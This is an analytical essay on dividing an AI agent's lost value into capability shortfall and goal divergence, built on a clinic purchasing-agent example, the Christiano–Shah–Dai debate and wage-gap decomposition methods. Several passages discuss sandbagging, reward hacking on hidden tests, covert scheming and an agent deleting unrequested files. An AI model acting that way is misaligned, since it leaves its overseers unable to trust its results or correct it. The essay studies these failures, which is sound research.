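# Separating capability shortfall from goal divergence in the value an AI agent loses for its principal

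## The principal's loss and its possible causes

A principal is a person or body that gives a task to an agent, who carries it out on the principal's behalf. The terms come from law and economics, where the agent is usually human, such as a broker or a manager who runs a company for its shareholders. Researchers in artificial intelligence have borrowed them, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) recounts. An AI agent is a program that chooses and takes actions by itself, such as placing orders or editing files. Its relationship to its users is much like a human agent's to a principal, since it has some freedom of action and may use it badly.

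Two different faults can make an AI agent lose value for its principal. The agent may do the job badly because it has facts wrong or reasons badly from correct facts, which is a capability shortfall. Or it may be doing a different job from the one the principal wanted, which is goal divergence. An agent can have both faults, so someone who wants to repair it, or decide whether to keep using it, would want to know how much of the loss each one caused.

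*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the costs of delegation into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and a "residual loss". The residual loss is the money equivalent of the welfare that the principal still forgoes because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the principal best. This definition covers a gap with any cause, but the paper assumes that everyone involved maximises their own utility, so it explains the gap by differing interests. For example, a manager who owns only part of a firm chooses activities that leave it worth less than if he owned all of it. A manager who honestly misjudges the market can lose the shareholders just as much money, but such errors fall largely outside the model. They are too common among AI agents, whose abilities are still uneven,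 to leave out.

### What an agent consists of

Calling a program an agent doesn't imply anything about its inner life. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use the word for anything that can be usefully described as pursuing goals. By this definition, a robot may count as an agent while it is working and as a piece of metal when someone recycles it for scrap. Saying that a program has beliefs and objectives is the same kind of description.

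The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it may meet, or the probability that it takes each action. For a single decision, the policy is just the option the agent picks. Three components produce the policy, and a car's route-finding program has all of them. The objective is what the agent's choices aim at, whether or not the principal wants it. The program's objective might be the shortest travel time, even if the driver would gladly accept a trip five minutes longer on a quieter road. The world model is the agent's beliefs about the facts and about what its actions will cause, such as which roads are open and how fast traffic moves on them. The planner is the process that turns the objective and the world model into actions, which for this program is the search for a route.

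Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, make do with two components, a specified goal and an optimisation algorithm that computes the best behaviour for it. The finer division helps because an out-of-date map and a faulty route search need different repairs. In symbols, with g for the objective, m for the world model, p for the planner and π for the policy:

π = p(g, m)

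A capability shortfall is a defect in m, p, or both. Goal divergence is a difference between g and the principal's objective.

Goal divergence can begin outside the agent. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps: the principal works out what she wants, conveys it to the agent, and the agent translates it into actions. A failure at either of the first two steps can leave the agent with the wrong g even if the program works as built. In their example, a developer sets too narrow a goal by telling a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation.

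### Measuring the loss

Let U be the principal's utility, a number for how good each outcome is by the principal's own lights. Let V(π) be the utility the principal can expect if the agent follows policy π in the world as it actually is, whatever the agent believes about that world. Let V* be the highest V that the available actions allow. The value loss is then

L = V* − V(π)

The principal's loss, L, is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no available policy would have served the principal better. The agent's own objective is not part of the definition of L and affects L only through the policy it helps to produce.

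The same difference appears in *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), which looks for something like a driving test that a human could give a robot. It calls a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, the policy falls short of the best achievable value by no more than ε, as measured by the human's reward function. The name is a little misleading here, because a robot with exactly the human's reward function but a defective planner could fail this definition, and a robot with an odd reward function could pass if its preferences happened to pick the right actions. To infer values from behaviour, Brown and colleagues also assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are optimal under its own reward function. That assumption sets the capability shortfall to zero, so any loss must come from the reward function.

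In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) allow for both capability shortfall and goal divergence by giving the principal and the agent separate utility functions and separate beliefs. They use this framework to examine when it makes sense to delegate. They measure loss using gambles that a decision-maker may accept or refuse. Accepting a losing gamble or refusing a winning one incurs a loss equal to the payoff at stake, as the principal values it. They average these losses over the gambles the principal might face and the states of the world she thinks possible.

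In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The average value is 2, so she always opens it and loses 5 a third of the time, for an expected loss of 1.67. If Bob decides for her, he first sees one of the values that the box does not contain, so he knows more than she does. But he acts on payoffs shifted from hers, up by 4 half the time and down by 3 the other half. His expected loss is 1.75, slightly worse than hers despite his better information.

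Herrmann and colleagues introduce the shift as misalignment, a difference between Bob's utility function and Alice's. A few lines later they refer to his "noisy perception", which sounds more like a fault in his beliefs. The loss is 1.75 on either reading, so the total does not identify its cause, however carefully someone computes it.

The example also shows that the loss depends on the benchmark. Alice decides as well as anybody could with her information, yet her loss is 1.67 by this measure because it compares her with someone who knows what is in the box. By the formula that Brown and colleagues use, her loss would be zero, because always opening is the best policy for a box with those odds and the formula does not count bad luck as a loss. The two benchmarks agree when the facts determine the outcome and the only question is whether the agent has them right, as in the example below.

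L also takes the set of available actions as fixed. Herrmann and colleagues treat the agent's "reach", its range of options, as a third factor beside beliefs and values. Better options raise V* itself, and this effect can outweigh everything else. They point out that Alice might sensibly delegate even to someone who tries to minimise her payoff, provided that his worst option is better for her than her own best option. L measures only how far the agent fell short of what was possible with its options, so a large loss does not prove that the principal should have done the job herself.

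### The clinic's purchasing agent

A clinic lets a software agent choose one of four suppliers, W, X, Y and Z, for an order. The clinic values each supplier in points on its own scale, which covers everything it cares about. The agent's only objective is the discount.

| Supplier | Value to the clinic | Discount | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 40 | Delivers late, so worth only 50 to the clinic; discount 40 |
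| X | 70 | 50 | The truth |
| Y | 55 | 60 | The truth |
| Z | 20 | 90 | Out of stock |

Both of the unusual beliefs are false. W delivers on time and Z has stock. The best supplier for the clinic is W, so V* is 100. The agent rules out Z, compares discounts of 40, 50 and 60 among the other three, and buys from Y. That is worth 55 to the clinic, so

L = 100 − 55 = 45

The clinic has a usable supplier, but on its own scale it has 45 points less than it could have had. The agent also fell 30 short by its own objective, because it settled for a discount of 60 when Z offered 90, but that shortfall is on a different scale and is not part of the clinic's loss.

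The agent plans perfectly given its beliefs, choosing the highest discount among the suppliers it thought it could use. Its capability shortfall therefore consists only of false beliefs, which keeps the arithmetic simple. With a faulty planner, it might have bought from X by accident, and the clinic would have been 15 points better off. Only the false belief about Z changed the purchase. The one about W had no effect because late delivery would not affect the discount, though it would matter a good deal to an agent that shared the clinic's objective.

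### Why the cause matters

A clinic manager who notices the poor purchase will probably try to fix the agent, first by giving it better information. This would be a sound approach if the agent shared the clinic's goals, but with an accurate stock list, this agent will place its next order with Z, the worst of the four for the clinic.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, separate "mistakes" from "misalignment" because the remedies differ. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know the line needs maintenance. To reduce mistakes, they recommend more capable AI, staged deployment, automatic checks on the safety of actions, and keeping the system out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, where the system knowingly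 causes harm that its developer did not intend, they recommend better oversight during training, followed by monitoring and access controls that treat the system like an untrusted insider. Although greater capability is a remedy for mistakes, they expect it to make a misaligned system harder to supervise as the system outgrows its overseers. They also concede that real cases will often involve both mistakes and misalignment.

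Much AI research proceeds as if the first list covered every cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an often unstated assumption that better optimisation will bring the principal more value. They accept it where the specified objective captures everything the principal wants, but prove that under certain conditions it fails badly where the objective leaves something out. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises supporting experiments by Pan and colleagues from 2022, in which more capable agents scored higher on a badly specified reward while the true reward fell.

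More capability may reduce the principal's loss or increase it, depending on what caused the loss. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares how well their programs do on tests the agents can see with how well they do on hidden tests. Weak and strong models alike do very well on the visible tests, but stronger models do better on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores, which the benchmark treats as a measure of reward hacking, therefore shrinks with general ability, though it remains even for the strongest models. Part of a weak model's gap may reflect its inability to build the program properly, in which case the gap mixes capability shortfall with goal divergence. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that more capability always makes the loss worse.

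People who evaluate AI systems already have to decide whether a failure comes from limited capability or divergent goals, and they use different rules. *ConflictBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents put human welfare first when interests conflict, has a judge read the agent's recorded reasoning after each failed task and attribute the failure to either insufficient capability or poor value alignment. The judge chooses capability only if limits of understanding or circumstance explain the failure entirely, so a case with both faults counts as an alignment failure. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents of AI systems covertly working against their users, instead instructs its classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. For example, a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may have an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may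 have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions.

Both rules put the whole of a failure under one heading. The clinic's agent has a wrong objective and two false beliefs, so either heading would leave something out. To divide the loss of 45 between the agent's pursuit of discounts and its errors about W and Z, we first need to know what it would have bought with the clinic's objective, with true beliefs, and with both.

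## Where a lack of capability ends and a wrong objective begins

Capability faults are easy to separate from faults in the objective for the clinic's agent because the example states its objective and beliefs. Real systems come without such a description, and researchers have disagreed about which faults belong to the objective. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He meant this as a statement about motives. He compared A to a human assistant, who is aligned with H if he does his best for her, even if he misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect. Teaching him more about H would make him a better assistant but no more aligned.

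Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system could still make serious errors, such as moral mistakes or building an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. He also called the definition extremely imprecise, since neither "trying" nor "what H wants" has a settled meaning for a machine. He rejected equating a system's motive with whatever its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that this is what motivates them. By his 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he was calling the property "intent alignment".

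### Two ways to divide the problem

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on mistakes and misalignment, read Christiano's proposal as a new way to divide the work of building AI that does what people want. In the established division, definition-optimization, developers define the desired behaviour, typically as a utility function, and then build a machine that optimises it. In Christiano's, which Shah called motivation-competence, they build a system that tries to help and then make it good enough to succeed.

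Shah preferred the motivation view mainly because it isolates the urgent problem. He thought a system that is trying to help would still make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He also expected small errors in motivation to do less harm than small errors in definition. A powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong definition can produce very bad outcomes, because a measure tends to stop tracking its intended goal when it is optimised hard (Goodhart's law). A slightly imperfect wish to help might do little damage, although he admitted that this depends on what "slightly" means. People are some evidence that the motivation problem is solvable, since Shah could imagine a person who was sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals. The motivation view also lets the system consult people as it works,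 which the definition view handles awkwardly.

He also listed drawbacks. The motivation-competence split is informal and hardly anyone had worked on it, whereas the other split can use the mathematics of expected utility.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised another problem, which is that motivation and competence can't be cleanly separated. Someone with a correct utility function could plug it into better optimisers as they became available. A perfect imitation of a helpful human would solve motivation, but there is no obvious way to make it more competent. Shah agreed that this was a drawback. He hoped to solve motivation and leave competence for later.

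The formula π = p(g, m) is closer to definition-optimization in that it treats the objective as a part someone could replace without changing the beliefs or the planner. This is an assumption about how the agent is built, and Dai's imitation shows how the assumption can fail.

### What ends up under "competence"

Dai's main objection was that the new split makes urgent problems easy to overlook. Helping people understand their own values and protecting them from manipulation by other AI systems both take skill, so they go under competence, where Shah's remark about urgency suggests they can wait. Dai thought they could not, because a well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral thinking could adjust. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive while sincerely trying to help.

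Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities, and he regretted writing that the excluded problems were much less urgent. But he still wanted a separate name for the motivation problem, so that people could compare it with the others. Shah was willing to drop the implication about urgency from the split itself, but he still thought the excluded problems were less urgent. He argued that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people to understand their values and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He was less optimistic about manipulation, because defending against it probably takes a very competent system.

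Dai replied that although realising this is easy, helping is hard. It is difficult even to tell what counts as "high-impact" without knowing the person's values. If her true values required her to spend everything on preventing space colonisation, spending money on anything else would be an irreversible loss. Shah had in mind a more ordinary kind of judgement, like the fair sense most employees have of which decisions need their manager's approval. An AI could have the same sense of what people would find crazy.

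They never agreed on the size of the problem. Christiano guessed that work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on motivation. Dai thought that well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as large a risk as badly motivated AI, and put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within 20 years. These were rough personal estimates. Shah eventually suspected that he had been discussing how to get AI systems to do what people want, while Dai had been discussing how to make the future go well.

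For dividing a loss, Dai's warning is mostly against reading too much into a label, since classifying a loss as a capability shortfall doesn't show how large or urgent it is. But his examples also raise a problem for the measure itself. L depends on U, the principal's own values, so if an agent changes those values, it is unclear whether the loss should be measured against the old U or the new one.

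Dai also complained about the word "alignment". He believed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had used it more broadly before Christiano narrowed it. Christiano thought most usage matched his own. The word's meaning is still unsettled. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals of alignment. Under "Task Reliability", a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Under "Social Judiciousness", it is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society, and under "Takeover Avoidance", if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Someone who holds the Task Reliability ideal has no reason to separate capability from goals, because every capability shortfall counts as misalignment.

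### An agent that is wrong about what its principal wants

Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and buys her some, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because he reads "what H wants" *de dicto*, as whatever she turns out to want. On the *de re* reading, it means the particular thing she wants, oranges, which A is not trying to get. Christiano called the *de re* reading defensible but less useful. On the definition-optimization view, the mistake falls under definition, which includes learning what people value.

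The clinic could have an agent of this kind. Its objective is whatever the clinic values, but it has wrongly concluded from old invoices that the clinic values nothing except discounts. It also shares the original agent's errors about W's deliveries and Z's stock. Let P(u) be the probability it gives to u being the clinic's utility function. Among the suppliers it thinks it can use, it chooses the supplier x with the highest value of

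Σ P(u) u(x)

If all the probability is on the function that equals the discount, this sum is the discount. The agent buys from Y, as the original did, and the clinic loses the same 45 points.

With a true world model, the original agent would buy from Z, which still leaves a loss. The new agent would learn what the clinic values as well as the facts about the suppliers, so it would buy from W and lose nothing. Its 45-point loss is therefore entirely a capability shortfall. In the formula, "discounts are what counts" belongs to g for the original agent and to m for the new one.

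This decides whether the clinic manager should bother writing the agent a memo about the clinic's priorities. But a memo may not be enough even for the new agent. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can never revise a belief it holds with probability 1, so if it is completely certain about the discounts, it will go on buying like the original until someone rewrites its beliefs. Aiming at "whatever she wants" helps only if the agent is not certain what that is. Christiano's aligned agent has this uncertainty, and it decides whether to ask H about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. Shah later likened it to the agent in an assistance game, a formal model in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible human reward functions and gathers evidence about which is right.

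A later reviewer of Christiano's proposal doubted that the distinction would hold in practice. The reviewer's example was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour using an assumption about how she makes choices. If the assumption is bad enough, the system infers an entirely wrong reward function and pursues it. It is hard to say whether such a system is mistaken about what she wants or is optimising something unrelated. One workable test is whether correct information about her wishes would change what the system does. Under this test the boundary is a matter of degree, since a system may respond to some kinds of correction and ignore others.

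### An agent that could do better but does not try

Some AI systems may deliberately perform below their ability, which looks like incompetence. Researchers call this sandbagging when it happens on a test. Under Christiano's definition, it is an alignment failure because the system is not trying to do what its operator wants. Under Task Reliability, the poor result is misalignment whether the system underperformed on purpose or did its best.

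The definition-optimization view classifies it differently. If the developers specified the right objective but training produced a system that does not pursue it, the fault lies in the optimization. This reverses the disagreement about the apples, where the loss was a definition failure under this view and a competence failure under Christiano's. So "competence" and "optimization" cover different parts of the problem, and someone who treated them as equivalent would unknowingly move losses from one cause to the other.

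Milder cases are harder to classify. A purchasing agent might have the facts right and rank the suppliers exactly as the clinic does, but compare only X and Y before ordering. It buys from X, and the clinic loses 30 points. If the agent cannot handle more than two suppliers at once, its planner is weak. If it could have compared all four but values saving its own effort more than the clinic would, its objective is wrong, even though it ranks the suppliers correctly.

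Choosing between these descriptions requires finding out what the agent can do when it tries, and researchers have ways to measure unused capability. The answer affects the remedy, because a stronger planner would fix the first agent, but the second already has ability it isn't using. Jha and colleagues raise the possibility that greater awareness of its own situation, which might prevent some incompetent errors, could even make a misaligned model better at sandbagging during evaluations.

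### A helper that consults an oracle

Dai tested the motivation-competence split on a hypothetical system with two parts. Developers build a perfect imitation of a human who wants to help H, then make it more capable by letting it consult a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. The imitation is careless, and some of its questions cause the oracle to optimise for something harmful, which usually destroys the world. Dai found it hard to say whether this was a failure of motivation, of competence or of both.

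Shah first attributed the failure to competence, because the imitation presumably did not want the world destroyed and did not foresee that its question would lead to that. Dai answered that motivation had failed as well, because once the oracle began its harmful optimisation, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. Shah replied that he had meant only the imitation. He would not apply the split between competence and motivation to the whole system, because it had no single motivation, but if pressed he would say that it failed on motivation. He did not think definition-optimization handled the case any better.

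Dai pointed out a problem with this answer. A design that Christiano favoured also amounts, in the limit, to a human with access to a superhuman oracle, so the split might not apply to that design either. Christiano instead held that "trying" makes as much sense for a system of many agents as for a single agent, and that the system of human and oracle is unaligned in situations where the human would ask a dangerous question. For systems that are trying to do several different things, he suggested a stricter wording, under which everything the system is trying to do must be what H wants. Shah then adopted roughly this view and withdrew his general statement about systems with many agents.

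Dai still objected that if alignment belongs to a system in a situation, it is unclear when anyone could call the system itself aligned. The objection seems fair, but it applies to most useful properties of machines. For example, a bridge is safe for a range of loads, which an engineer has to state.

Much of the dispute depends on where the agent stops and its surroundings begin. If the imitation is the agent, then the oracle is part of its world, and the imitation's fault is a false belief about what its questions will cause, which is a capability shortfall. If the agent is the whole system, its parts have different objectives and there is no single g to put in the formula. H's loss is the same in both cases, but where the boundary is drawn affects the repair. Dai asked about a case where researchers work out in advance which questions are safe, and thought it would be odd not to count this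 as progress on motivation. Shah counted it as making an already well-motivated imitation more competent.

### Behaviour that fits no stable objective

Some systems also do too little for talk of their motives to make sense. Christiano gave the example of an assistant that cannot recognise the person it works for or communicate with her, and Shah gave that of a program that reads handwritten digits. Shah went further and said that probably all deep learning systems were still too weak for anyone to speak coherently of their motivation. His remark is a poor guide to current systems, which are much more capable than those he was writing about and can work towards a result over many steps.

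However, more capability does not guarantee a single objective. Christiano gave the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that chooses actions to maximise its expected reward. He thought even AIXI did not seem to be "trying" to do just one thing, since it could put great effort into results other than reward when it seemed to know that no reward would follow.

Suppose that a purchasing agent, given the same information every time, orders from each of the four suppliers equally often and in no pattern. Its orders are worth 61.25 to the clinic on average, so its expected loss is 38.75. This is less than the loss of 45 from the original agent, which consistently pursues discounts. The loss is well defined, but the orders don't determine its cause. The agent might have either the clinic's objective or the discount as its objective, with a planner that works at random.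 It might also be indifferent between the suppliers, but indifference would fit any orders.

This agent is misaligned under Task Reliability but not under Takeover Avoidance, because people who hold the second ideal separate the results of optimisation from accidents and random errors. On Christiano's account, there may be no answer to whether the agent is misaligned. The definition-optimization view doesn't resolve this either, since it assumes that the machine optimises something, and both Christiano and Shah thought it quite likely that the AI systems people build would not fit that assumption. Researchers can still measure, without naming an objective, how much a system's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

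The classification determines whether it makes sense to speak of correcting the agent's objective. If the agent has no objective to replace, a sentence such as "with the clinic's objective, it would have chosen W" describes a different agent.

### Information and principals as separate axes

Travis LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* sets out three axes of misalignment: how well the system's formal objectives capture the principal's true goals, how transparent and verifiable the system is to its principals, and whose interests count as the principal's. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. Even a system with a perfect objective can count as misaligned if nobody can effectively monitor or verify its outputs.

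The information axis concerns a difference in knowledge between principal and agent, which is distinct from capability shortfall. For example, a clinic may be unable to see that its agent is chasing discounts. If the clinic and the agent both wrongly believed that W delivers late, neither would know more than the other, but the clinic could still lose points because of the error. A planner whose principal can see it reasoning badly does not clearly fit on any of the three axes.

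The objectives axis differs from g too. LaCroix holds that an AI agent has no values of its own, only the objective function that people program into it. Christiano used evolution to argue that a system can come out of training with motives other than the objective it was optimised for. If he is right, a developer could check the objective function, find nothing wrong with it and still have an agent with the wrong g.

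The principals axis specifies whose value is lost, which Christiano's definition takes for granted by using a single H. If the clinic's storeroom staff preferred Y to every other supplier, the purchase that lost the clinic 45 points would lose them nothing, and the agent's objective would have served them well. Anyone dividing the loss between capability shortfall and goal divergence therefore has to choose a principal first, then repeat the division for each additional principal.

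Jha and colleagues distinguish harms from misdirected competence from harms from incompetence. Takeover by a powerful AI system is in the first group, and the harms of a model that has learned shallow or biased associations from its training data are in the second. They use the distinction to explain why safety researchers want incompatible things. For example, reducing a model's tendency to state falsehoods would help with the second group but might make a misaligned system more dangerous. The distinction sorts threats by type but does not divide a single loss between the two causes.

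Both papers discuss predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. LaCroix treats biased arrest records as a fault in the objective, because arrests are a poor proxy for what the principal wants to know. Jha and colleagues treat the biased associations such a system learns as incompetence. Either can be correct, depending on what the system aims to predict. If it aims to predict crime and treats arrests as an accurate record of it, it has a false belief, whereas if it aims to predict arrests, it has the wrong objective, though it may predict them very well.

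## Splitting the loss by correcting one component at a time

The clinic's original agent has one stated objective and two known false beliefs, so we can ask what it would have bought if someone had corrected only the objective or only the beliefs. Comparing these purchases is the most direct way to divide the 45-point loss, but it gives more than one answer.

Let V(g, c) be the value to the principal of what an agent does with objective g and capability c, even if g differs from the principal's objective g_P. Capability here means the world model and the planner together. The agent's objective and capability are g_A and c_A, and c* is a faultless capability, with a true world model and a planner that makes the best use of it.

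In the corrected-objective counterfactual, V(g_P, c_A), the agent has the principal's objective but keeps its own beliefs and planning. In V(g_A, c*), it keeps its own objective but has an oracle world model, which is a true model of the world given to it hypothetically or in an experiment. (This differs from the question-answering oracle in Dai's example.) The clinic's agent already plans perfectly, so it needs only a true model to reach c*.

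| Objective | Beliefs | Purchase | Value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | The agent's own | Y | 55 |
| The clinic's | The agent's own | X | 70 |
| Discount | True | Z | 20 |
| The clinic's | True | W | 100 |

If the agent is given the clinic's objective but keeps its old beliefs, it still thinks that W delivers late and is worth only 50, so it chooses X. If it is given true beliefs but keeps its old objective, it learns that Z has stock and takes the discount of 90.

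### Two orders, two answers

Someone who corrects the objective first gets these parts:

goal part = V(g_P, c_A) − V(g_A, c_A) = 70 − 55 = 15

capability part = V(g_P, c*) − V(g_P, c_A) = 100 − 70 = 30

Someone who corrects the beliefs first gets these:

capability part = V(g_A, c*) − V(g_A, c_A) = 20 − 55 = −35

goal part = V(g_P, c*) − V(g_A, c*) = 100 − 20 = 80

Both pairs add up to 45 because both routes start at 55 and end at 100. But in the first calculation the agent's errors account for twice as much of the loss as its objective does, while in the second the objective accounts for more than the whole loss.

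The interaction term is the amount by which the effect of one correction changes if someone has already made the other:

I = V(g_P, c*) − V(g_P, c_A) − V(g_A, c*) + V(g_A, c_A) = 100 − 70 − 20 + 55 = 65

Correcting the objective gains 15 points with the old beliefs and 80 with true ones, a difference of 65. Correcting the beliefs loses 35 points with the old objective and gains 30 with the clinic's, also a difference of 65. This difference is the interaction term, and the two orders of correction split the loss the same way only when it is zero.

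The term is large here because the error about W affects only an agent with the clinic's objective, and the error about Z affects only a discount-seeker. Which correction matters therefore depends on the objective the agent has when its beliefs are corrected.

A capability part of −35 means that correcting the agent's beliefs while its objective is still wrong makes the clinic 35 points worse off. The error about Z was protecting the clinic from the agent's objective, which helps only as long as the agent wants discounts. The goal part can also be negative, if an odd objective happens to steer the agent away from an option that its false beliefs overrate. Negative parts also occur in trained systems, as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents earned less of the true reward.

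If one part is negative, the parts also can't be read as percentage shares of the loss. A goal part of 80 is 178% of the loss, which makes sense as the effect of repairing the goal but not as a share of blame.

### The same problem in wage gaps

Economists and demographers have faced this ambiguity for decades. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa devised a method in 1955 for dividing the difference between two groups' averages into parts, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version in 1973. Economists usually apply it to the pay gap between men and women. One part of the gap reflects differences in characteristics such as work experience, and the other reflects differences in what employers pay for the same characteristics.

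Suppose that men in some trade average 15 years of experience and earn £2 an hour for each year, while women average 10 years and earn £1 for each. The men earn £30 an hour and the women £10, so the gap is £20. The men's five extra years of experience explain £5 of the gap at the women's rate and £10 at the men's rate. The "unexplained" remainder, which people often take as a measure of discrimination, is therefore either £15 or £10.

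Oaxaca called this an "index number problem". Jann (2008) explains in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* that a researcher can settle it by assuming what pay would be without discrimination. If employers underpay women and pay men correctly, the men's rate is the right one for valuing experience, and the explained part is £10. If they overpay men and pay women correctly, the women's rate is the right one, and the explained part is £5. The wage data do not show which assumption is true. Jann adds that the unexplained part also includes the effects of differences in unmeasured characteristics, so it can be a poor measure of discrimination under either assumption.

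In the wage example the two answers differ in size but agree that experience widens the gap. They can also disagree in sign, as Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* They compared deaths among men and women in intensive care whose heart rates on admission were raised but not extreme. Mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for the men. Differences in admission measurements added 2.1 points to the gap when judged by how those measurements related to mortality among the women, but reduced it by 0.7 points when judged by the relationship among the men. A doctor could conclude from the first figure that the men arrive sicker, and from the second that they arrive slightly healthier or much the same. Neither the second figure nor the gap itself was statistically distinguishable from zero, so this case is better evidence that the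 conclusion can change than that it can reverse.

Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets, though the change was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. With TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data, the counts were 76 and 19. Quintero and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that small samples and badly specified models don't fully explain the sign changes. The clinic example supports this argument, since all of its values are exact and the sign still depends on the order.

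### What to do with the interaction

Quintero and colleagues advise researchers to report both directions because they see no general reason to prefer one. In their hospital example, it is unclear whether the two directions answer different practical questions. For an AI agent, the questions are easier to tell apart because someone can repair the agent, and the repairs happen in some order.

Suppose the agent places one order a week. The clinic manager can update the stock list tomorrow but must wait 13 weeks for a developer to change the objective. If she updates the list at once, the agent buys from Z for 13 weeks, and those orders are worth a total of 260 points. If the developer could change the objective first and she updated the list 13 weeks later, the agent would buy from X in between, and those orders would be worth 910 points. Both plans end with the agent buying from W, but the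 second yields 650 points more. The calculation for each plan should therefore correct the components in the same sequence as the repairs.

A fixed order can also suit a question unrelated to repairs. Correcting the objective first gives a capability part of 30, which is what the clinic would have lost if the agent had the right objective and made the same errors. That seems the natural figure for someone asking how much the clinic loses to honest mistakes. Correcting beliefs first gives a goal part of 80, which is what the clinic would lose if the agent had all its facts right but kept the wrong objective. This is the better figure for someone who expects the agent's knowledge to improve while its objective stays the same.

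Another option is to leave the interaction out of both parts and report it separately. Starting from the agent as it is, the goal part is 15, the capability part is −35 and the interaction is 65. The first two figures are the effects of making each repair alone, and the third is the difference between the effect of making both and the sum of those two. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defends this choice with the economist Biewen's argument that an interaction is a joint effect and belongs to neither factor. The paper's example is instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. The original method credits the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient is added second.

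The same paper claims that separate reporting makes the results independent of the order of changes. This is true once the starting point is fixed, but Jann also gives a reverse version, which starts from the other group. In the clinic example, the reverse version starts with the fully corrected agent and puts the faults back one at a time. Restoring the wrong objective adds 80 to the loss, restoring the false beliefs adds 30, and the interaction is −65, so the total is still 45. The starting point is the evaluator's choice, though there is usually a good reason to start from the agent that exists.

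The remaining option is to average the orders. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game, gives each component its average effect over all possible orders:

goal part = (15 + 80) / 2 = 47.5

capability part = (30 − 35) / 2 = −2.5

With two components, this is the same as giving each component half of the interaction. In labour economics, Reimers proposed a similar method in 1983, which values characteristics at the average of the two groups' rates. In the wage example, it would attribute £7.50 of the gap to differences in characteristics.

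| Method | Goal part | Capability part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective first | 15 | 30 | |
| Beliefs first | 80 | −35 | |
| Separate term, from the actual agent | 15 | −35 | 65 |
| Separate term, from the corrected agent | 80 | 30 | −65 |
| Average of both orders | 47.5 | −2.5 | |

Averaging over the orders is suitable when somebody needs exactly one number for each cause and has no reason to favour an order. It treats the components evenly, and the parts always add up to the total loss. But no repair the manager could make would change the clinic's value by −2.5. Quintero and colleagues object to Shapley averaging because it hides the disagreement when the two orders give opposite signs. A manager who saw only the −2.5 would probably decide that the agent's beliefs hardly mattered, although correcting them would lower the clinic's value by 35 points or raise it by 30, depending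 on the order. For decisions about repairs, the four original values are more useful than any of the splits, and they fit in a table of four rows.

### Separating beliefs from planning

"Capability" has so far meant beliefs alone, because the clinic's agent plans perfectly. Suppose its planner is also weak and can compare only X and Y, however many suppliers are available. The agent still wants discounts and has the same false beliefs, so it buys from Y as before, and the loss is again 45. Each of the three components (goal, beliefs and planner) can now be corrected or left as it is, which gives eight combinations, each with a value.

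| Corrected components | Purchase | Value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y | 55 |
| Objective | X | 70 |
| World model | Y | 55 |
| Planner | Y | 55 |
| Objective and world model | X | 70 |
| Objective and planner | X | 70 |
| World model and planner | Z | 20 |
| All three | W | 100 |

A true world model alone makes no difference to this agent, because the agent never looks at W or Z. With only a better planner, the agent would look at all four suppliers but still think that Z is out of stock, and Y offers a higher discount than W or X, so it would still choose Y. The two corrections have an effect only in combination, and whether that effect is good for the clinic depends on the objective.

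An oracle world model therefore does not fix a weak planner. Even with the clinic's objective and a true model, the agent buys from X and still loses 30 of the 45 points. An evaluator who assumed the planner was sound might conclude that the attempt to correct the objective failed. The parts add up to the whole loss only if the fully corrected agent achieves V*, the best value available, so a test that corrects the agent's beliefs and objective but not its planner can leave some of the loss not assigned to any component.

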